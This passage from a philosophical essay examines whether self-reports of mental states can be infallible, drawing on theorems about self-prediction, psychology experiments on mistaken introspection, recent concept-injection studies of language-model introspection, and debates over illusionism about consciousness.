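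Aerts proved a different kind of limit, that every observer has some properties it cannot observe perfectly. He used a *diagonal argument*, which applies a test to itself. A simple argument of this type supposes that each state of an observer is a way of answering yes or no about any observer's state, including its own. Some states may have the property of answering "no" about themselves. To detect this property perfectly, the observer would need a state that answers "yes" about exactly those states that have it. If this state answers "yes" about itself, it lacks the property and should have answered "no". If it answers "no", it has the property and should have answered "yes". Both answers lead to a contradiction, so no such state exists.

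All three arguments are about completeness. The three-bit record can't show the machine's whole state, but it can match any three of the other bits, and a different three a moment later. The machine could also print all eight bits one at a time, since the paper is outside it and has enough room. Likewise, someone who cannot be aware of everything in their brain might still be unable to be wrong about a headache.

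In quantum theory, people have derived contradictions from cases where observers measure themselves, by equating an observer's experience of seeing a value with symbols in a formal language. Hansen and Wolf (2018), in *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem*, are suspicious of these results because they doubt that any such language can fully express what an observer experiences. Their doubt does not affect the counting argument about the eight-bit machine, which is about bits and not experience. But applying that argument to a person requires assuming that what the person is aware of depends only on the state of some part of their brain. Most materialists will accept this, though someone with Bogardus's view of the mind will not.

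### Predicting oneself

Kleene's theorem also helps to show what programs cannot determine. In 1953 Henry Rice considered questions about what programs compute, such as whether a program ever gives the answer 7. He proved that no single procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

Suppose a procedure could correctly predict, for any program, whether it will ever give the answer 7. A programmer could then write a program that obtains its own text and applies the procedure to it. The program gives the answer 7 if the procedure predicts that it never will, and otherwise never gives that answer. So the procedure is wrong about this program.

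Many programs are predictable despite Rice's theorem. A program consisting of the instruction "print 7", for example, will print 7. The theorem also concerns idealised programs with unlimited memory. A machine with only eight bits of memory and no outside input must, within 256 steps, either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there. A larger machine could therefore work out everything the smaller one will ever do. Nor does the theorem apply to whether a register holds 1 *now*, because that isn't a question about what a program computes.

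Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine could not fully predict its own future even if it obeyed the deterministic laws of classical physics. To make the prediction, it would need complete information about its present state, including the state of the part that stores this information. But storing the information changes that part, so the information is already out of date. Popper compared such a machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes so long to describe his life that he falls further and further behind.

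Popper was attacking determinism, and it isn't clear that he succeeded, since an event can be determined even if nobody inside the system can predict it. He is more persuasive about self-description, but his argument, like Breuer's, is about complete information. A machine can still correctly predict that its fan will start in ten seconds, as long as making the prediction doesn't affect the fan.

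### "I am in state A"

In *Minds and Machines* (1960), Hilary Putnam compared a machine that reports a present state with a person in pain. His example was a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that moves along a tape of symbols. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies what the machine prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

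Suppose the table has the machine print "I am in state A" whenever it is in state A. It would be odd to ask how the machine found this out. It ran no test and used no evidence, because the printing follows directly from the state. Putnam thought it is odd in the same way to ask someone how they know they are in pain. But if a machine prints "vacuum tube 312 has failed", it makes sense to ask how it found out, and the answer might be that it has a circuit for testing tubes. This is more like asking someone how they know they have a fever.

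State A is what Putnam called a *logical* state. The table defines it by its relations to other states, to the tape and to what the machine prints, so the machine could be made of vacuum tubes or of clerks with pencils. A tube failure is a *structural* state, which depends on what the machine is made of. Putnam wanted to show that some traditional puzzles about the mind also arise for machines, where nobody is tempted to solve them by supposing that there is a soul. He was not arguing that machines feel pain.

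His comparison explains well how a report can be direct, but not how it could be infallible. The instruction for state A ensures that the machine prints the sentence whenever it is in that state, which makes state A something like self-intimating. For infallibility, the machine must also never print the sentence in any other state, and this instruction does not ensure that.

In a small machine, the engineer can check every line of the table. This is harder if the machine can copy text from its tape, because someone might write "I am in state A" on the tape and the machine might copy it while in another state. No procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given sentence. An engineer who wants a guarantee that the machine never errs about its own state has to design it so that this is easy to prove.

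Time is also a difficulty, because a Turing machine normally prints one symbol at each step and may well have left state A by the last letter of "I am in state A". Armstrong had the same worry about the time it takes to say "I am in pain now". Putnam's example avoids this problem only if the whole sentence counts as a single symbol.

The table describes an ideal machine. In a real one, a short circuit might start the printer while the machine is in state B. Someone could reply that the machine has then stopped following the table, so it isn't really in B or any other state the table defines. This reply is like Lewis's suggestion that false beliefs about pain might be impossible by definition, and it doesn't help a person reading the printout. A more sensible view is that the machine follows the table nearly all the time, and the printout is a copy of its state with some probability of error.

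### Asking a machine whether it works

Many computers test themselves when they start. Suppose a machine is designed to check its memory and light a lamp marked "all tests passed" only if it finds no fault. A fault in the testing circuit could light the lamp even when the memory is faulty, and the lamp would look the same as on a working machine. An engineer could add another circuit to test the first, but that one could also be faulty. Aerts raises the same problem for observers. An observer can't tell whether its own observation was perfect, and a second observer who checks the first can't tell whether that check was perfect either.

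Von Neumann described a simple memory in which a fault leaves no trace. It sends out a pulse at every other time step and stores one bit by whether the pulses fall on even or odd steps. If it misfires once, the pulses shift from even steps to odd ones. From then on, it behaves exactly like a fault-free memory that had stored the other bit all along. He warned that a larger machine that feeds its outputs back into itself may likewise store its errors and perpetuate them.

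The engineer can help catch such errors from outside by putting a voltmeter on the register and comparing the reading with the record. The voltmeter may be faulty too, but it is unlikely to have a fault that exactly hides the machine's. A voltmeter built into the machine would be one more part that could fail, and a fault in the power supply might affect both it and the record. Researchers can make similar outside comparisons with language models, whose internal states can be measured.

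A register that serves as its own record cannot be wrong about what it holds. But if someone asks a machine whether it has this design and it prints "I use my register directly", those words come from another part of its memory. A machine with a broken copying wire could contain the same words.

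## How accurate are self-reports when they can be checked?

Psychologists can't check a report of a headache the way an engineer can check a machine's record with a voltmeter, but they have found other ways to catch people making mistakes about their own minds. Most of their experiments test people's explanations of why they did something. Someone can be wrong about why they prefer a pair of stockings and still be right about how the stockings feel, so it matters what each experiment tested.

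### Why did you choose that one?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

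The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar experiment about job applicants. Hearing that an applicant had spilled coffee at the interview greatly changed participants' judgments of the applicant's flexibility, but they didn't realise it had influenced them. Their explanations closely matched the guesses of outside observers. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that participants were guessing too, using the same everyday theories about what influences people. This inference is reasonable because participants and observers made the same mistakes, which suggests that they used the same method. If both had been right, their agreement would show little about how they reached their answers.

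Nisbett and Wilson denied that people have special access to the causes of what they do and think, but allowed that people know their current sensations with "near certainty". A shopper who says that the last pair of stockings feels softest may be describing the feeling accurately, even though she is mistaken about what made her prefer it.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would defend a choice they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed immediately in about 13% of these trials. Including those who later said they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. Some people praised features that only the rejected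 face had, such as earrings. The researchers called the failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

The following year they compared the explanations people gave in swapped and ordinary trials, and found few differences in detail, emotion or confidence. People may also make up their reasons when nobody has tricked them, but the similarity doesn't show that they do, because a made-up explanation can sound just like a true one.

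The participants were wrong about which face they had chosen a few seconds earlier, and about why they had chosen it. The trick doesn't show that they were wrong about how the face in front of them looked, and a man who says he likes the earrings may well like them now.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In 1978, he and Joseph LeDoux described one patient, known as P.S., who saw pictures of a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. The claw reached only his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and the snow reached only his right. He then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

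P.S. almost certainly chose the shovel because of the snow, but the half of his brain that explained the choice had no information about the snow. His explanation was immediate and apparently sincere, but wrong. He was right, however, that he had seen a claw.

Foundationalists can accept these results, since they don't claim that people are infallible about causes. But many also say that a person believes they are in pain because of the pain, and can tell that this is so. A claim about what a belief is based on is at least partly a claim about what causes it. If people can be so wrong about why they chose a photograph, their confidence that a belief is based on an experience is weak evidence that it is.

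### Do people know what they are experiencing now?

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that most people are poor judges of their present experience, even when they reflect on it calmly and carefully.

Schwitzgebel begins with emotion. He asks whether joy always feels much the same, and whether it is in the head, in the chest, or nowhere in particular. Many people find these questions difficult, though they can answer equally basic questions about cars at once. He thinks the difficulty is more than a lack of words, because the feeling itself seems unclear. Someone who can't name the shade of orange of their car may still know exactly which shade it is.

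His wife sometimes tells him he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He honestly tries to find any anger, finds none, and says he isn't angry. He thinks he is usually wrong in these cases, because his wife reads his face better than he reads his own feelings.

A defender of introspection can reply that Schwitzgebel was angry but didn't feel it, so he made no mistake about his experience. Schwitzgebel doubts that this is true every time. He is probably right, but his wife's reading of his face can't settle the matter, since a face might show anger whether or not the person feels it.

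Schwitzgebel's best case concerns vision. Most people he asks say that a fairly wide area, such as a square foot of desk, looks clear to them at any one moment. But the eye picks up fine detail only in a central region one or two degrees across, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Readers can try a test he takes from Daniel Dennett, in which they draw a playing card without looking at it, fix their eyes on something straight ahead, and slowly bring the card in from the side. Most people are astonished by how close to the centre of their vision the card must come before they can tell a jack from a king.

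Schwitzgebel suspects that people overestimate how much of a scene they see clearly because of how they check. When someone wonders whether a part of the scene looks clear, they usually move their eyes to it, which makes it look clear.

He accepts that the card test measures what people can identify, which may differ from what they experience. Expectation and memory might fill in the edges of the scene. Or perhaps, as with the speckled hen, an experience can represent the edge of a desk as detailed without representing the details. People would then be right that the edge looks detailed and wrong only in expecting to be able to describe the details.

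Reports about mental images raise similar doubts. Schwitzgebel asks readers to picture the front of their house and say how much they can picture at once and how sharp the edges are. Many become unsure. When Francis Galton asked people in 1880 to picture that morning's breakfast table, some described an image as bright as the real scene and others reported almost nothing. Schwitzgebel argues elsewhere that people who report vivid images don't consistently do better on tasks that seem to require imagery, such as rotating a shape in the mind. Their reports may be wrong, or the tasks may not depend on conscious images.

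In denial of blindness, people who have lost their sight through damage to the visual areas of the brain insist that they can still see. They walk into furniture and describe things that aren't there. They are wrong about whether they can see, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether they are also wrong about their experience. A patient who mistakes vivid mental images for sight could be correct in saying "it looks to me as if there is a chair". If the patient has no visual experience at all, that report is false, and people can be wrong about even the most obvious feature of their experience. A defender of infallibility might also say that these patients are too confused to introspect carefully.

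Schwitzgebel grants that some cases are easy. When he looks at a bright red object in good light, he finds it hard to imagine being wrong that he is experiencing red. But he considers this judgment no safer than "there is a book in my hands". Descartes would have answered that Schwitzgebel might be dreaming about the book. Schwitzgebel replies that dreamers make absurd judgments, such as taking a seal for one's sister and seeing nothing odd about it, so a dreamer might also judge that they are experiencing red when they aren't. Chalmers could say that this judgment contains no red and so isn't a direct phenomenal belief, but that wouldn't help the dreamer, who can't tell whether the judgment contains red.

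### What could a report be checked against?

Nisbett and Wilson knew that their stockings were identical, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how much of another person's visual experience is clear. A brain scan won't provide that knowledge, because scientists work out which brain activity goes with which experience partly by asking people what they are experiencing. If a scan and a report disagree, the scientists have to decide which to trust.

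Makers of early thermometers, like researchers who study introspection, had no table of true values to consult. They made progress partly by checking whether their instruments agreed. This check is harder to apply to introspection because two people who describe their mental images differently may both be right, whereas two thermometers that give different readings in the same bath cannot both be.

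Schwitzgebel faces this difficulty too. To show that people overestimate how much looks clear to them, he needs some idea of how much really does. His evidence is better at showing that people are unsure and often change their first answers than at showing what the right answers are.

*Introspective Insecurity* (Bayne, 2015) cautiously defends introspection. When someone pinches themselves and attends to the feeling, it seems almost impossible to doubt. Bayne suggests that introspection may indicate how far to trust it, as sight does when a scene looks foggy. He thinks this gives introspection some credibility unless there is evidence against it. But P.S. seemed sure about the chicken shed, so confidence is useful only where it goes with accuracy.

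Bayne distinguishes singling out an experience from saying what kind it is. A person can pick out a bird in the sky as "that thing there" without recognising that it is a bird. Likewise, someone may be able to attend to a feeling and wish it would stop without knowing whether it is anger or anxiety. Bayne, a moderate optimist, claims only that people can usually single out their experiences. Most of Schwitzgebel's questions require more than this. Some, such as whether joy always feels the same, also require people to generalise from memory, so someone could answer them wrongly without being mistaken about a present feeling.

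Bayne calls a judgment about experience *scaffolded* if the person is also inclined to make a matching judgment about the world. Someone who judges that they have an experience as of a red tomato, for example, will usually be inclined to judge that there is a red tomato. Judgments about mental images have no matching judgment about the world, which may explain why they seem difficult while judgments about experiences of red seem easy. If so, this is awkward for classical foundationalists, who wanted judgments about experience to support judgments about the world, not the reverse. But the fact that two judgments go together doesn't show which supports which.

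In 2013 Uriah Kriegel published what he called a "hesitant" defence of introspection, replying to Schwitzgebel that introspection can be trustworthy enough to count as evidence even if it is far from infallible. This seems right, since someone with a poor sense of smell can still learn something by sniffing the milk. But it is a much weaker claim than the traditional one, and people who accept it will want to check introspective reports against other evidence wherever they can.

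### Setting the state first

Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that experimenters studying people can't set a particular internal state directly and then ask about it. They can do this with a language model, a program that continues a text one piece at a time, calculating long lists of numbers, called *activations*, in a series of layers. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model's fluent talk about its inner life is not evidence that it has one. But researchers can change the activations and see whether the model's answers change too.

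The first tests of self-reports by language models compared the models with outside observers. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. A model did this better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggested that the first model had some information about itself that the records lacked.

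In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected that Binder's models needed special training and that differences between two models might explain the result. They tested 21 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families without extra training. For pairs of sentences that differed slightly in grammar, they measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence and asked the model which was better English.

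If a model consults its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one of the same design trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. The models were good at judging grammar, so they hadn't simply failed to understand the question.

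A second dispute concerned *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Gemini was sometimes right. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) reports separate tests in which models did no better than chance, and were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's. It concludes that the models were relying on general knowledge of what high- and low-temperature text looks like, which any reader could also use.

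### Injected thoughts

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study that tested self-reports by changing the state they were about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is a later version. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern associated with bread. He then gave the model a prompt that said a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. While the model processed this prompt, he added the bread pattern to its activations.

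To succeed, the model had to answer yes before mentioning the concept, name the right concept and remain coherent. If it had mentioned the concept first, it might have worked out the answer by reading its own words. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. With no injection, the public models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the result.

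In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", a model denied having any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm, so the injection had affected its wording even though it didn't report one. Opus 4.1 also did much worse when the prompt didn't mention injections and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It gave answers suggestive of introspection in two of 50 trials.

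Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's earlier answers, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the word, the model tended to accept it as intentional. Its report depended on its earlier activations, and he could make the report false by changing them. Armstrong's self-scanning brain could be misled in a similar way.

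A report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. For example, a model can correctly call itself a language model because its makers trained it to say so. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar concern from Morris and Plunkett. Lindsey's injections address it by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too. But he also wanted the report to come from a representation of the state *as* a state, not just from an impulse to say "bread". He acknowledges that his evidence for this was only indirect.

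### Something odd, or bread?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, March 2026) repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, March 2026) studied how detection works, mainly in Google's Gemma3-27B. Lindsey co-wrote the second paper, so it is not fully independent of his earlier study.

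| Model | Reports an injection when there is one | Also names the concept | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% or more | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different settings and concepts. Each figure for Qwen and Llama comes from the layer where it was highest, and their true false-alarm rates could be several per cent because there were so few control trials.

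Qwen and Llama were much better at reporting that a concept had been injected than at naming it. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever had been injected. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting the pattern before the answer began, Qwen reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in the later layers. They concluded that the models detect an anomaly but not its content, and that continuing the injection during the answer pushes the models towards the right word. They compared this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something is going on in their minds and then guess what it is.

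Their controls also give reasons for caution. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one of its better settings, it still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than this, so a bias toward saying yes explains only some of its reports.

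*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether the models were detecting a change to their activations or only that something was unusual. The researchers added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

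This is a good objection to the claim that the models detect *injections*, but a weaker one to the claim that they have some access to their own states. Someone may correctly report feeling strange without knowing whether a drug or bad news caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. But they point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside the model became too large. The rule's output would be accurate and would depend on the model's state, but few people would call this introspection.

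Settling this requires looking at how a model produces its answer. In Gemma3-27B, Macar and colleagues found that some components in earlier layers respond to injections and suppress later components that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This mechanism is more complex than a single threshold, but it could still be a general detector of unusual activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also identified components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. It interprets them as functional metacognition, meaning that the model processes information about its own state before it answers.

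Training greatly affects the accuracy of these reports. Before it was trained to answer as an assistant, Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B could distinguish the two cases only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Suppressing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests produced the large increase shown in the table, so a model's usual answers may understate what it can report.

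### Information that never reaches the answer

Ferrara tested eight smaller open models and found no ability to report changes in their internal states. Across 78,000 measurements, he altered those states and asked the models whether anything had changed. He then calculated how often a run with a change got a higher score than a run without one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models got 0.5007.

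The information was available inside the models. In two models, a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could detect whether there had been a change with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but expressed less confidence after a change. Ferrara also trained a model to report changes, and it then classified all 200 test runs correctly. Reports can therefore be made very reliable, but they still depend on a process connecting them to the state, like the wire between the register and the record, and 200 correct answers don't show that this process can't fail.

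His result is compatible with the positive ones, because the models he tested had at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) and he used different alterations. It shows that a model can contain information about its own state without being able to report it.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tracked the gap between the information in a model's activations and the model's reports during training. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations at one of them and asked it which one. Early in training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). In the released base version, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. This result may be compatible with those for Gemma, even though the base version had no assistant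 training, because a model inclined to say yes to everything will fail when asked whether something changed but may still do well when asked which sentence changed.

The task may be easy, which would make the 89.6% score less impressive. Rubin and colleagues used injections four times as large as the typical activations, and the model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when they made the change at a later layer. They also found that even networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, carried some information about which sentence had changed. A model that can report such a disturbance may still be unable to report how it reached an ordinary answer.

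These experiments measure whether, and how reliably, a model's words depend on its internal states. In some large models they do, for some states and some of the time. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting patterns associated with pain into a model. The patterns changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could detect them at the point where the answer formed. The model could also be trained to name them without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Even if the model had reported pain every time, this would have shown that its words depended on the patterns, but not whether it felt anything.

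## Could the givenness of experience be an illusion?

When Qwen reported an injected thought and wrongly called it "apple", it correctly detected a change inside itself but misidentified it. *Illusionists* think human introspection makes a similar mistake all the time. On their view, when someone sees red or feels pain, introspection detects a real brain state but wrongly presents it as having phenomenal character, which nothing has.

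Keith Frankish named the view illusionism, and Daniel Dennett was its best-known defender. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares consciousness to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. Scientists who saw someone apparently do this could revise physics to allow for psychic forces, look for an explanation in known forces such as electromagnetism, or decide that it was a trick and try to find out how it worked. Frankish recommends treating phenomenal character as a trick.

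Illusionists accept that people have pains, if a pain is just a state that injuries cause and that makes people wince, but they deny that there is anything it is like to be in this state. Frankish uses the term *quasi-phenomenal* for the physical properties that people mistake for phenomenal character when they introspect. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever feature of the brain leads people to think they are having an experience with a certain red quality. Their reports could track this feature very reliably and still misdescribe it.

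Frankish's strong illusionism implies that there is no phenomenal character to be given. He distinguishes it from *weak illusionism*, which says that phenomenal character is real but that introspection misrepresents it, for instance as impossible to describe or infallibly known. Weak illusionism is enough to deny infallibility, but it allows that experience might still be given.

Dennett compared conscious experience to a computer desktop. A user can move a file by dragging its picture into a picture of a folder, although the machine contains nothing like a folder. An important difference is that a desktop has a user looking at it, while Dennett denied that the brain contains a *Cartesian theatre*, an inner stage where experiences appear before an audience. On his view, the illusion shows up only in what people judge and say about their inner lives.

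### Bensinger's argument

The writer Rob Bensinger agrees that it seems undeniable that he is experiencing an exact shade of red when he looks at a chair, but he thinks he must deny it because of the following argument.

1. If people know about the exact redness of red, it affects their brains.
2. Nothing outside physics affects their brains.
3. The exact redness of red cannot be reduced to anything physical.
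4. So the exact redness of red is not real.

Premise 1 is similar to the point that a record carries no information about a register it isn't connected to. If a brain would be in the same state with or without any redness, it is hard to see how its owner could know the redness was there. For premise 2, Bensinger relies on how much physicists already know about what can influence a brain. Premise 3 comes from what Chalmers called the *hard problem* of consciousness, the problem of explaining why any physical process should have phenomenal character. Mary knew every physical fact about colour vision and still seemed to learn something from seeing the tomato.

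The premises imply only that either there is no such redness or nobody knows about it. Bensinger finds it untenable that people can't know they are conscious, so he concludes that there is no such redness.

He accepts that when he looks at the chair, light reaches his eyes and his brain extracts accurate information from it. But he thinks his brain misrepresents its own activity as a concrete inner world, with qualities too specific to follow from physics. He compares this to an optical illusion, which persists after one has stopped believing it. A calculator that could introspect might get 2 + 2 right and still misperceive its own calculations as fluffy.

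The obvious objection is that redness is given, so people can't be wrong about it. Bensinger replies that he doesn't know how anyone could build a brain or a computer with infallible access to its own workings. The brain produces a picture of itself, and no law of physics or computer science guarantees that the picture is true. He raises this doubt to stop people from rejecting his conclusion before they have looked at the argument. It is not one of his premises, and it would not show that redness is unreal.

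As it stands, the doubt is too sweeping, because a register that serves as its own record can't be wrong about what it holds. But that guarantee covers only *this* voltage, and the belief that redness is irreducible to physics goes well beyond "this". Chalmers's direct beliefs, which contain the qualities they are about, are also guaranteed to be true. Yet he allowed that zombie Mary, whose concept has an empty slot, might also think she had learned something. So even if beliefs that contain a quality are infallible, that doesn't settle whether anyone has one.

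### Which premise is wrong?

Physicalists who believe that experience is real reject premise 3. Some, such as Armstrong and Lewis, define experiences by their causes and effects. Others, such as Papineau, say that experiences are physical but still seem to be more than physical because people think about them with special concepts.

Frankish challenges these physicalists to say what phenomenal character is, if it is more than a quasi-phenomenal property. Suppose one of them answers that it is just the brain state that makes people believe in an indescribable red quality. Frankish believes in that brain state too, so the disagreement may seem to be only about a word. One of Bensinger's critics made a similar complaint about the name "illusionism", pointing out that nobody calls Einstein an illusionist about space and time, even though he showed that people had been wrong about them. Bensinger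 thinks the disagreement is substantial, because the features he denies are central to what most people mean by consciousness. On his view, phenomenal character is more like phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things gave off. They eventually stopped believing in phlogiston, rather than concluding that it was really oxygen.

Dualists, who hold that experience is not physical, accept premise 3. Those who think that experience acts on the brain reject premise 2. Their view makes it easy to explain how people know about their experiences, but it implies that physics alone can't account for everything that neurons do. Other dualists are *epiphenomenalists*, who hold that the brain produces experiences but experiences don't affect the brain. They can accept premise 2, but they must reject premise 1 if they think people know about their experiences.

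A different reply is that physical and mental explanations don't compete. Mr Smith died because a bullet entered his heart, because someone pulled a trigger, and because someone had recently insured his life. All three explanations are true. In the same way, a person may scream both because certain nerve fibres fired and because they felt a sharp pain. On this view, premise 2 is true only of physical explanations, so it doesn't rule out experience having effects.

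The example supports the reply only if experience is reducible to physics. Someone who knew every physical detail of the killing, including what happened in the killer's brain, could work out how the bullet, the trigger and the insurance each contributed to it. But the critic who gave this example agrees with Bensinger that experience can't be reduced to physics. In that case, the physical details wouldn't settle whether the person who screamed felt anything. They would seem to guarantee the scream either way, so it is hard to see what the feeling contributed.

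### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Chalmers described a closely related problem in 1996, which he called the *paradox of phenomenal judgment*. He thought that physical science cannot explain consciousness. But judgments such as "I am conscious" influence what people say and do, so cognitive scientists should be able to explain them by describing what happens in the brain. Such an explanation would not mention consciousness, so consciousness seems irrelevant to why people say that they are conscious. If Chalmers had a zombie twin, physically identical to him but with no experiences, the twin would have written the same book about consciousness.

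Maung (2023), in *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, points out that explaining a judgment doesn't refute it. Suppose a thirsty man in a desert believes, from wishful thinking, that there is water ahead, and there is. His belief is true, but he lacks justification for it because the water played no part in producing it and he was right by luck. Likewise, Maung argues, the paradox of phenomenal judgement threatens only people's justification for believing that experience exists, and doesn't show that the belief is false.

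This is correct, but most people think they *know* they are conscious and haven't merely guessed right. Maung tries to supply the justification with Gertler's idea that an introspective judgment contains the experience it is about. Parts don't cause the wholes they belong to, so the experience could justify the judgment by being part of its content, even if it had no effect on the brain. Premise 1 would then be false.

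If Maung's defence of acquaintance works, it explains how he knows that he is conscious, but not why he says so. He would have written the same defence even if he had never had an experience. Anyone who accepts this has to treat the truth of his sentences about consciousness as a coincidence, even though his private judgments are not true by luck.

### Is an illusion of experience already an experience?

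The oldest reply to illusionism is that it refutes itself. Maung quotes a version that the philosopher William Seager calls the "obvious argument", which runs roughly as follows.

1. If consciousness is an illusion, it only seems to exist.
2. But if something seems to exist, that seeming is a conscious state.
3. So consciousness exists.

Step 2 is based on the idea that experience leaves no gap between how things seem and how they are. A straight stick can look bent in water, but according to the objection, if someone feels as if they are in pain, then something already hurts.

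"Seems" has two meanings, however. When a white wall seems pink at sunset, the word describes how the wall looks. When someone says it seems incredible that a glass of water contains more molecules than there are stars in the observable universe, they are giving an opinion, which need not involve anything looking or feeling a certain way. Illusionists use "seems" in a sense closer to the second. They mean that people are disposed to judge that they have experiences with phenomenal character, or that their brains represent them as having such experiences. Step 2 is not obviously true of this kind of seeming, since a system with no experiences might make judgments and represent things. The argument therefore assumes that the seeming is felt, which illusionists deny.

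A representation doesn't need to have the properties it represents. The word "red" can be printed in black, and a brain state that represents a pain needn't hurt. But Frankish grants that it is hard to explain how a brain state could represent phenomenal redness if nothing has ever had it. A photograph is of a particular dog partly because light from that dog reached the camera, but a quality that nothing has ever had couldn't cause a brain state in a similar way. Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, avoids the question by denying that introspection represents such qualities. In his view, people judge that there is a red quality and that they know what it is like, but when they try to contemplate it, they are "contemplating nothing whatsoever".

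Maung argues that judgments are not enough, because experience and judgment can vary independently. A newborn baby is conscious but makes no judgments about consciousness. If the light on a white box slowly turns red, someone watching may still judge that the box is white, even though it now looks red. People with *blindsight*, caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can make correct judgments about things they say they don't see. A person with very blurry eyesight might learn no more about those things, but would see them.

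These examples show that sensing differs from judging. Illusionists can agree, because they believe in sensory states and deny only that these have phenomenal character. They can say that the baby has sensory states but is too young to have the illusion. They can also point out that the person with blurry sight judges that they are seeing something, while the person with blindsight doesn't. To use the examples against illusionism, Maung must assume that the baby's states have phenomenal character.

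His simplest argument is that if illusionism were true, there would be nothing it is like to be a person, and he knows that there is something it is like. Chalmers argues similarly that people sometimes feel pain, that nobody does if illusionism is true, and that illusionism is therefore false. Chalmers admits that illusionists will accuse him of assuming what he has to prove.

They would be right, but this doesn't make the argument worthless. Anyone who argues against a very radical view has to start from something its defenders reject. A person with a toothache can reasonably be surer that it hurts than of Bensinger's premises about physics and reduction. But illusionists expect people to be this sure even if illusionism is true. If the realist appeals to how certain people feel, the illusionist can explain that certainty away, so the realist has to say that the evidence is the toothache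 itself.

### Why would infallibility seem obvious?

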